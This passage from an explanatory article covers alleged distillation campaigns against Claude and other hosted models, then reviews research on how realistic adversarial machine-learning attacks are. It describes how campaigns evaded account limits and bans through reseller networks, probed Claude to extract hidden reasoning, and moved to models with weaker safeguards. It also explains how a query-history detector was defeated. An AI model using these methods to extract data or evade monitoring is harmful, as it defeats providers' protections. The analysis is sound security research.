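The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The alleged targets include Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

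### Accounts, resellers and query limits

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so customers there use resellers, often called transfer stations. They pass their customers' requests to Claude through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards, or with service keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

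Per-account limits do little against such a network. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, which a daily limit of 1,000 would have allowed. Moonshot's forwarded requests came through 5,380 accounts and averaged fewer than six per account per day, so a limit strict enough to stop them would make the service useless to almost everyone.

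Banning accounts has a similar weakness. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that traces an account to a reseller still doesn't know which company is collecting the answers. Closing the account may affect several companies, or only an unrelated customer.

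A single prompt doesn't reveal a distillation campaign. A request to analyze sales data or fix a program looks the same whether the customer wants the answer or a training example. An attacker searching for an adversarial image, by contrast, sends many near-identical images, which a detector can compare. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all focused on the same narrow ability.

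Spreading requests over several providers makes even that pattern harder to see, because each cloud company or reseller may see only a small part of the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that automatically switch to another route when one provider blocks them, and that use services which combine many models behind one interface and hide who is sending the requests. They also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which lowers the cost.

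A company can also obtain a model's outputs without sending it any requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese developer. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect conversations. If so, many of the prompts were real users' questions, and their wording would not distinguish them from other customers' prompts.

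### What outsiders can check

The accusers hold most of the evidence. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence by comparing network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. These methods are sensible, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and publishing them would reveal customers' data and help attackers avoid detection.

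Some of the claims go beyond what network traffic alone could show, such as which pipelines a company built internally and what it trained with the results. Anthropic may have learned these details from the companies' own prompts. According to the September report, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal training infrastructure. Such prompts would be strong evidence, but only Anthropic can examine them.

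Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and used the campaigns in its February post to argue for US controls on exports of advanced chips. It claimed in the post that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Counts of exchanges can show that companies collected answers, but not how much the answers improved their models.

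The dates in the government advisory don't fit together, which weakens it as independent confirmation. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all after that period had ended. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time for the original V3 and R1.

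The agencies may have been thinking of later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 and V3.2 later in the year. Some of the listed models could have contributed to those versions, but then the stated period is several months too short. The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. Here too, the agencies may have meant an update.

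These errors suggest that nobody carefully checked the advisory's lists, and they make it a poor source for which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't show that the campaigns never happened. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, GPT-oss-20b, is an open model that anyone can download and run, so using its outputs would not require fraudulent accounts or a hosted service.

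The two September documents also differ about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report says that only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which it says Zhipu abandoned. Both documents could be right, since Anthropic reported a selection of cases, but it is odd that Anthropic would leave out the more successful attempt on its own model.

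### Replies and ordinary practice

DeepSeek has answered the earliest accusations, which concerned R1. When *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers said the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI. This reply concerns a model trained before 2025 and doesn't address the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in July 2026. Detailed public replies from the other companies are hard to find, so most public information about the later accusations comes from the accusers.

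Other critics accept that the companies used Claude's outputs but question how much this mattered. The AI newsletter Interconnects responded to the February accusations in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* It considered DeepSeek's reported use too small to have had much effect, but thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's use was more substantial. It also noted that prominent early research on reasoning models had built on Gemini's outputs. The September figures weaken the argument that DeepSeek's use was too small to matter, because at July's rate the company's accounts would have made 150,000 exchanges in about four hours.

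The remaining argument is that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate and widely used, but complains that these companies copied another developer's model in secret, through fraudulent accounts and against that developer's terms of service. The two sides therefore disagree more about permission than about the technique. A researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand of Gemini's answers is using technically the same method as a company that collects 23 million of Claude's.

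Anthropic also objects that distillation copies a model's abilities but not its safeguards. A student model doesn't include the separate programs that check the hosted model's inputs and outputs, and it may not learn to refuse the same requests if the collected exchanges contain few refusals. However, the student's developer could add its own safeguards.

### Controls on accounts and on reasoning

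Anthropic tries to identify a whole reseller network, and the company behind the requests, before acting against individual accounts. It looks for irregular activity in account metadata and uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts. When it is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It can also require customers to verify their identity if they show signs of reselling access or working from an unsupported country.

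Other controls reduce what each account can collect. Claude summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic added what it calls preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning was based on.

These controls burden honest customers. A developer who wants to know why a model made a mistake gets only a summary of its reasoning. Preserved thinking restricts programs that shorten or correct a conversation before continuing it, which developers may do to save money. Identity checks inconvenience anyone who travels or shares an account, and some people have good reasons not to send identity documents to an AI company.

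Anthropic also limits what its best model, Fable, will do in certain fields. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, but Fable's safeguards on that subject foiled the attempt. Zhipu's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but one company alone can't prevent an attack from continuing on other models, as this one did.

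Attackers also test the controls. In one case Anthropic describes, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. A high rejection rate in such a test is a poor indicator of how much an attacker can eventually collect, because the attacker can drop the methods that failed.

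The US agencies recommend "subtly" altering responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is less likely to alert an attacker than a refusal, but it misleads customers who are wrongly suspected.

Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier, though against customers who used Claude to develop competing AI models rather than to distill it. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, safeguards hidden from users made its answers less effective for such work. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). A day later, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that it was abandoning the hidden safeguards. It called them "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place. Flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model.

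### The reported fall in harvested data

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract.

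The reported reduction covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects. If Anthropic used to detect nearly all extraction and now misses half, the true reduction is smaller than reported. The wide range also suggests that the measurement is uncertain or varies a lot between campaigns. Anthropic had already announced new classifiers and stricter account checks in February, and the largest campaign it has measured began to appear in its counts in May. It would take several months of data to tell whether attackers have again found a way around the controls.

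Even a large reduction in exchanges might leave enough to be useful. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report made together. A fall of 99% would leave about 1.5 million. In September, Anthropic said it had found significant gains from distillation in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not say how many fewer.

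*Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026), a brief on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new safeguards against distillation below 0.1%. It also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and considers the system about as robust as its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. The brief doesn't specify whether the false-positive rate applies to requests, conversations or accounts. This matters to customers because wrongly banning one in a thousand of them could interrupt many businesses, whereas wrongly blocking one request in a thousand would only be a nuisance.

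Even if a provider wrongly blocks only a small fraction of honest requests, most of the requests it blocks can be honest when few requests are hostile. Suppose it receives 100 million honest requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 100,000. If distillers also send 3 million requests a day and the provider catches 90%, then 2.7 million of the 2.8 million blocked requests are hostile. But if the controls deter distillers, who cut back to 30,000 requests a day, the provider catches 27,000 of those and still blocks 100,000 honest ones. Almost four out of five blocked requests then come from honest customers, and that share grows as the controls deter more attackers.

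### What a student can learn from summaries

In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues asked how much a student model can learn from the summaries and answers that providers still return to every customer. Earlier tests of defenses had measured the student right after distillation, but a real competitor would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

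Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers from the student model to start from. If the student solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.99⁸). If imitating a teacher raises the success rate to 10%, the chance becomes 57%, which gives reinforcement learning many more correct answers to reinforce. Distillation is therefore useful even if the student only learns to solve more problems occasionally.

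The experiments fit this explanation. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone improved small models more than distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. These results are also some of the best public evidence that distillation could help a competitor who already knows how to train a good model, though the models tested were much smaller than Qwen or Kimi.

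Javaheri and colleagues compared students trained on full traces with students trained on summaries that a weak model had expanded into longer solutions. With an open 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, students at first learned less from the summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of problems. On an easier set, the students trained on summaries sometimes forgot more of what they already knew. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers also tried Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces from it for comparison.

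The experiments covered only math problems, the teachers were not the companies' strongest models, and no student that received reinforcement learning after distillation had more than 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is easy on math problems because a program can check the answers. The researchers expect the same approach to work for programming, where tests can check the result, but they did not try it. A summary of several hours of work on a large program might leave out details that a student could not fill in.

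They also tested antidistillation sampling, which changes a teacher's outputs so that students learn less from them. At settings that cut the teacher's own performance by 10% or 30%, the student did worse after distillation but almost fully caught up after reinforcement learning. The harm lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's performance by 86%. This is a second problem with the agencies' advice to alter responses subtly, because at least with this method, subtle changes had little lasting effect on the student. Even the mildest setting would probably degrade responses too much for paying customers.

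Anthropic counts the reasoning tokens that distillers extract, while Javaheri and colleagues measure how well a student model performs after learning from material that distillers can get without extracting hidden reasoning. Extraction could therefore fall by 99% while a competitor with enough accounts loses little by collecting summaries instead. But bans and identity checks reduce the number of summaries a competitor can collect, whereas the experiments gave the student as many as it needed.

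Comparing the two would require training a student on whatever a determined distiller can still gather under the October controls, then applying reinforcement learning and measuring how much the student improves for a given cost. The result would depend on the assumed attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) similarly argues that no one can settle whether a defense that alters outputs works until someone specifies what the attacker can do. In the paper's tests of antidistillation sampling, different assumptions about the attacker led to different conclusions.

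Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers should look for groups of related requests, because no control on single responses can separate a mathematician who wants every step of a proof from a company that wants to train on it. They think this is hard to do in time to stop a campaign, because the requests come from many accounts in different places. Anthropic's attempts to link accounts to an organization follow this approach. They would be less effective against a buyer like SenseTime, which can collect transcripts without opening an account. To stop that, the provider has to find the intermediary recording the conversations, and the people in those conversations may not know they are being recorded.

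## What practitioners report and how realistic the attacks are

In 2020, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others at Microsoft studied 28 companies in 11 industries and found only six ready to assign staff to making their models robust, or hard to fool, according to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025). Researchers disagree about whether the other 22 were neglecting a danger or had correctly judged that nobody was likely to attack them in this way.

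### What practitioners know about attacks

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites four studies, including Microsoft's, that suggest people who build machine learning products are either unaware of attacks on models or unconcerned about them. Practitioners in one of the four studies often had no clear idea what such attacks involve.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey in which Kathrin Grosse and others asked 139 practitioners which attacks worried them and whether they had experienced any. Some reported real cases of evasion and of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. But the practitioners' answers, which Grosse presented at a research seminar in July 2022, suggested that they did not see most of the published attacks as a problem. Attendees from industry repeatedly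 said "Real attackers guess" during the seminar, according to the paper.

Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice. If many of them don't know what an attack on a model looks like, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks took place.

### What outsiders can reach

A later survey avoids this problem by asking about products instead of attacks. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners whether third parties could access their training data, send inputs to their model, see its outputs or obtain the model itself. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. About half the participants had models in production, and three quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

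The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, let third parties send inputs and see outputs but gave them neither the model nor the training data. Another 25.1% allowed no access at all, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. A quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the four questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, 44% reported the most common arrangement and 33% allowed no access.

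Only 7.7% said that their model was publicly accessible, and 4.1% allowed access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The conditions for black-box evasion were met in 34.6% of cases, and those for extraction through queries in 35.3%. About another 10% let outsiders see outputs but not choose the inputs, a setting researchers have rarely studied.

Grosse and colleagues also compared how many queries products allow with how many published attacks need. The table's third column shows the total share of participants whose products would allow at least the lower figure in each row.

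| Queries | Participants with this limit | Participants allowing at least this many | Black-box evasion papers | Extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – | – | – |
| fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 44.4% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 28.9% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 24.1% | 1 | 16 |
| more than 100,000 | 1.1% | 16.7% | 0 | 10 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries, because most attacks need between 100 and 100,000 and few products have a limit in that range. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a product that allows a million. More than half of the products that accept any queries would allow at least 1,000, so the published attacks look less far-fetched in the third column than in the second. Grosse and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that attacks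 needing at least 100 queries would still apply to over a quarter of the sample.

Two other results favor the attacker. Of the participants, 27.2% worked with only 10 to 100 input features, and an attacker needs few queries to copy a simple model with so few inputs if it returns scores. In addition, 48.1% of participants adapted models made by others. If those original models are public, an attacker may be able to use them as surrogates.

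The researchers found no statistically significant relationship between participants' knowledge of AI security and whether they restricted access to data, models, queries or outputs. They suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more. For example, a translation service has to accept text from strangers, however well its developers understand the risk.

### How far to trust the answers

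Grosse and colleagues put their margin of error at about 6 percentage points. That figure assumes a random sample, but they recruited unpaid, English-speaking volunteers through personal contacts, social media and online communities, including one devoted to machine learning security. Recruiting this way could bias the results by more than 6 points, in a direction that is hard to guess.

The answers also depended on wording. When asked whether third parties could query the model, 48.1% of respondents said no, but only 36.5% said none when asked how many queries were possible. The questionnaire grouped clients with employees as people inside the company, so a competitor who signs up as a customer might not count as a third party. Some developers who said nobody could access their model may have shipped it in an app without realizing the file was readable.

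The survey excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, and it closed in July 2023. It therefore provides little evidence about products that send users' requests to a large language model run by another company. Such products have become much more common since then.

### Attackers who don't compute gradients

Prompted by the remark that real attackers guess, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of more sophisticated attackers. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check.

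Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks. Eykholt and colleagues, summarizing the same work, list blurring, cropping and misspelling. A scammer can blur a bank's logo without a surrogate model, gradients or any knowledge of machine learning.

This shows that simple tricks cause problems for a modern detector, but it is weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else, because the sample contained only pages on which the model was uncertain. If a scammer had used a gradient to make the model confident that a page was harmless, that page would not have been in the sample. At the end of their slides, the researchers ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

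They also argue that a real attacker has to defeat more than a model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The system's response isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered it. In a review of 88 papers on attacks and defenses from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, the researchers found that 78 considered only deep learning and just three gave a cost in dollars.

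Query counts can misrepresent the effort an attack takes because they leave out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A scammer whose pages stay online for only a few hours might prefer the third-place method. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing instead of using an attack algorithm.

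Gradient-based attacks are even less practical against network intrusion detectors, which look for signs of an attack in a company's internal traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that these detectors are not meant to answer outsiders' queries and that their input features depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. But it considers the most practical attack to be changing the traffic blindly, without querying the model or knowing anything about it, so its argument against gradient-based attacks doesn't imply that the detectors are safe.

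### The steps before an attack

Eykholt and colleagues examine what someone would need to carry out an attack described in a paper from a leading 2023 security conference. The target is a model that flags suspicious access to hospital patients' records. A doctor or nurse who wants to open a forbidden record also opens other records in a pattern that makes the forbidden request look normal. The paper assumes that the attacker can read the model's parameters and knows all or part of the hospital's access log.

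An average week in the paper's data has 82,498 record requests. When the attacker knew the whole log, the detector failed to flag 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the covering requests. When the attacker knew only part of the log, it missed 70% of the forbidden requests and 25% of the covering ones. Eykholt and colleagues take that part to be 30% of the log, or 24,749 requests. They estimate that a physician who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140 requests a week. The estimate is rough because several people may open one patient's record, but even ten times as many would be far too few. The attacker would probably need help from the hospital's technical staff, and someone with that help could bypass the detector.

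Eykholt and colleagues then examine four documented attacks, including the one on Proofpoint's mail filter. They say that three of the four targets exposed a way to query the model by design, and that nobody seems to have monitored it. This is too harsh on Proofpoint, because its scores reached strangers by accident, in returned mail. But they are right that attackers had to explore each system before they could exploit it. Most research papers skip that stage by giving the attacker unlimited queries.

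To test whether a provider could notice the exploration, the researchers attacked an image classifier 100 times with a black-box method. Without a detector, every attack succeeded, after 63 queries on average. With Blacklight, which looks for near-identical queries, only 24 succeeded, or 13 if the classifier had also had adversarial training. But the detector stored only the last 50 queries, and almost every attack succeeded once the attacker sent enough harmless pictures between steps to push the earlier queries out of storage. The researchers concede that monitoring only slows this kind of attack, and that someone could also train a surrogate with ordinary-looking queries and attack the surrogate offline.

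Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had full access to deployed machine learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

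Attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. They also found that objects built to fool a camera tended to work in only some video frames, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning sign. Unlike most research on attacks, this evidence comes from real products, but the paper doesn't name them or give success rates, so outsiders can't check how general the findings are.

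### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues, whose employers include the security company CrowdStrike, argue that most businesses should not pay for robust models yet. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. The researchers compare costs with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. The two models then make equally many mistakes when

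(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z, which simplifies to z = pA.

If the model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, even before counting the cost of training. If one input in 100,000 is an attack, the robust model must lose less than a thousandth of a percentage point of accuracy to be worth having.

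The formula assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that a fraudulent loan may cost far more than an honest borrower's default, because the fraudster can move the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake and 1% of inputs are attacks, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 to 8.7 percentage points. Whether the formula favors an ordinary model or a robust one therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much more they cost than ordinary mistakes, and few companies know these numbers.

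Raff and colleagues conclude that attacks are "less probable in most business contexts", but they based the probabilities on judgment, not measurement. They rate black-box evasion as realistic and all white-box attacks as impractical, with a probability close to zero. They make an exception for models that companies ship to users, since a motivated attacker can take one apart. The exception covers a large part of the market, including every phone app with a readable model file.

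The paper's weakest argument is that stealing a model is unrealistic because building one would be easier. Its example is a translation service with over 100 languages. A thief would have to repeat the attack for more than 5,000 language pairs, and the copy would be no better than the original. The argument dates from a 2023 preprint. Since then, according to Anthropic, companies capable of building their own language models have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Even an incomplete copy of an ability can evidently be worth having, because a company can add it to a model it already has.

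*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes a different case against worrying about theft through queries, arguing that a thief would find it easier to hack into the computers that store the model, much as spies usually attack the software around a cipher rather than the cipher itself. That may be true for a thief who wants the exact weights, but distillers needed only the model's answers, which the provider was already selling.

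### Reachable models and exploitable models

Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 review of attacks on phone models, explain why a readable model file doesn't always put users at risk. They distinguish attackers who control a model's inputs from those who can read or alter the model and those who can observe it running. Reading the model is often practical, but controlling the input on someone else's phone is much harder.

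Suppose someone extracts the model from an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer. They can then use their own computer to find changes, too faint to see, that make the model label a melanoma "harmless" in any photograph they have. To hurt a patient, they would have to alter that patient's photograph in this way. But the patient takes the picture, and it goes from the phone's camera to the model without leaving the phone.

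The attacker could try to put malicious software on the patient's phone, but software with enough control to alter the picture could probably alter the displayed diagnosis instead, which requires no knowledge of the model. They could persuade the patient to install a fake version of the app, but a fake app can show any diagnosis the attacker chooses. Or they could put a mark on the patient's skin, which the patient would notice. In each case, either the extracted model doesn't help or the attack is impractical.

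If an insurer used the same model to check claims, a dishonest customer could alter their own photograph before sending it. The model and the alteration would be the same, but the attacker would now supply the input.

Spam filters are always in this position, because the spammer writes the message. The table compares these products with others on the three things an attacker might need.

| Product | Can the attacker get the model? | Can the attacker write the input? | Can the attacker see the result? |
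|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer app, against another patient | yes | no | no |
| Face check on the attacker's own phone | yes | yes | yes |
| Hosted spam filter | no | yes | with a test mailbox |
| Network intrusion detector | rarely | partly, through their own traffic | rarely |
| Hosted language model | no | yes | yes |

The second column matters most for evasion. If the entry there is "yes", an attacker can use a surrogate or trial and error to get around a "no" in the first column, but a "yes" in the first column doesn't make up for a "no" in the second.

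### What the skeptics' evidence leaves open

Much of the skeptics' evidence concerns gradients, but an attacker can do without them. The teams in the phishing contest used none. They sent hundreds of queries and learned from the answers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the same argument by describing an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. For the owner of a filter, a blurred logo that gets through is as much of a failure as a carefully computed pattern. But the difference affects the choice of defense, because adversarial training against faint pixel changes may do nothing about blurred logos.

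The distinction between reachable and exploitable models also applies mainly to evasion. Someone who wants to copy a model doesn't need to control anyone else's input. A rival developer can take the skin cancer model out of the app and sell it in another one without any contact with patients, and distillers can write all their own prompts.

The number of attacks that go unnoticed is the hardest missing figure to estimate. Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread so evenly around 50 that the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. This lack of data isn't evidence that many attacks go unnoticed, and someone who assumes that many do could justify any amount of spending on defense.

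Raff and colleagues recommend having people thoroughly check a random sample of a model's decisions. If experts examined 3,000 randomly chosen messages that a spam filter had accepted and found no attacks, the company could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than 0.1% of accepted messages. Unlike the phishing study, this check would include messages that the model was sure about. But the experts would have to recognize any attacks in the sample, and even then, a service that accepts ten million messages a day could be letting through nearly 10,000 attacks a day.

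### Different goals and different evidence

Some of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from the research. Scientists who want to know whether a model has learned to recognize a cat have good reason to give the attacker every advantage, since a defense that works only against a weak attacker may be hiding the flaw instead of fixing it. A manager who has to protect a product this year wants to know which attack is likely and what it would cost to prevent. Raff and colleagues say explicitly that research on unrealistic attacks has scientific value, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that the findings they criticize are still significant; neither group claims that the attacks don't work.

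Eykholt and colleagues object when reviewers hold defenses meant for products to the scientist's standard of withstanding every conceivable attacker. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defenses at two major security conferences in 2023. They suspect that this standard leads researchers to give up on useful but imperfect defenses. For example, a detector that stops three quarters of attacks would fail it, though many companies would be glad to have one.

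Other disagreements are about facts. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks are less effective on real cloud services than published success rates suggest, and attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers test them. The recent attacks that use public models as surrogates succeeded on commercial language models most of the time, though by the researchers' own definitions of success. Further tests on live services could narrow this difference. Another factual disagreement is whether stealing a model is worthwhile, and evidence since 2023 has weakened the case that it isn't. It is still unknown how often criminals use anything more sophisticated than a blurred logo, and the companies that run the filters are best placed to find out.
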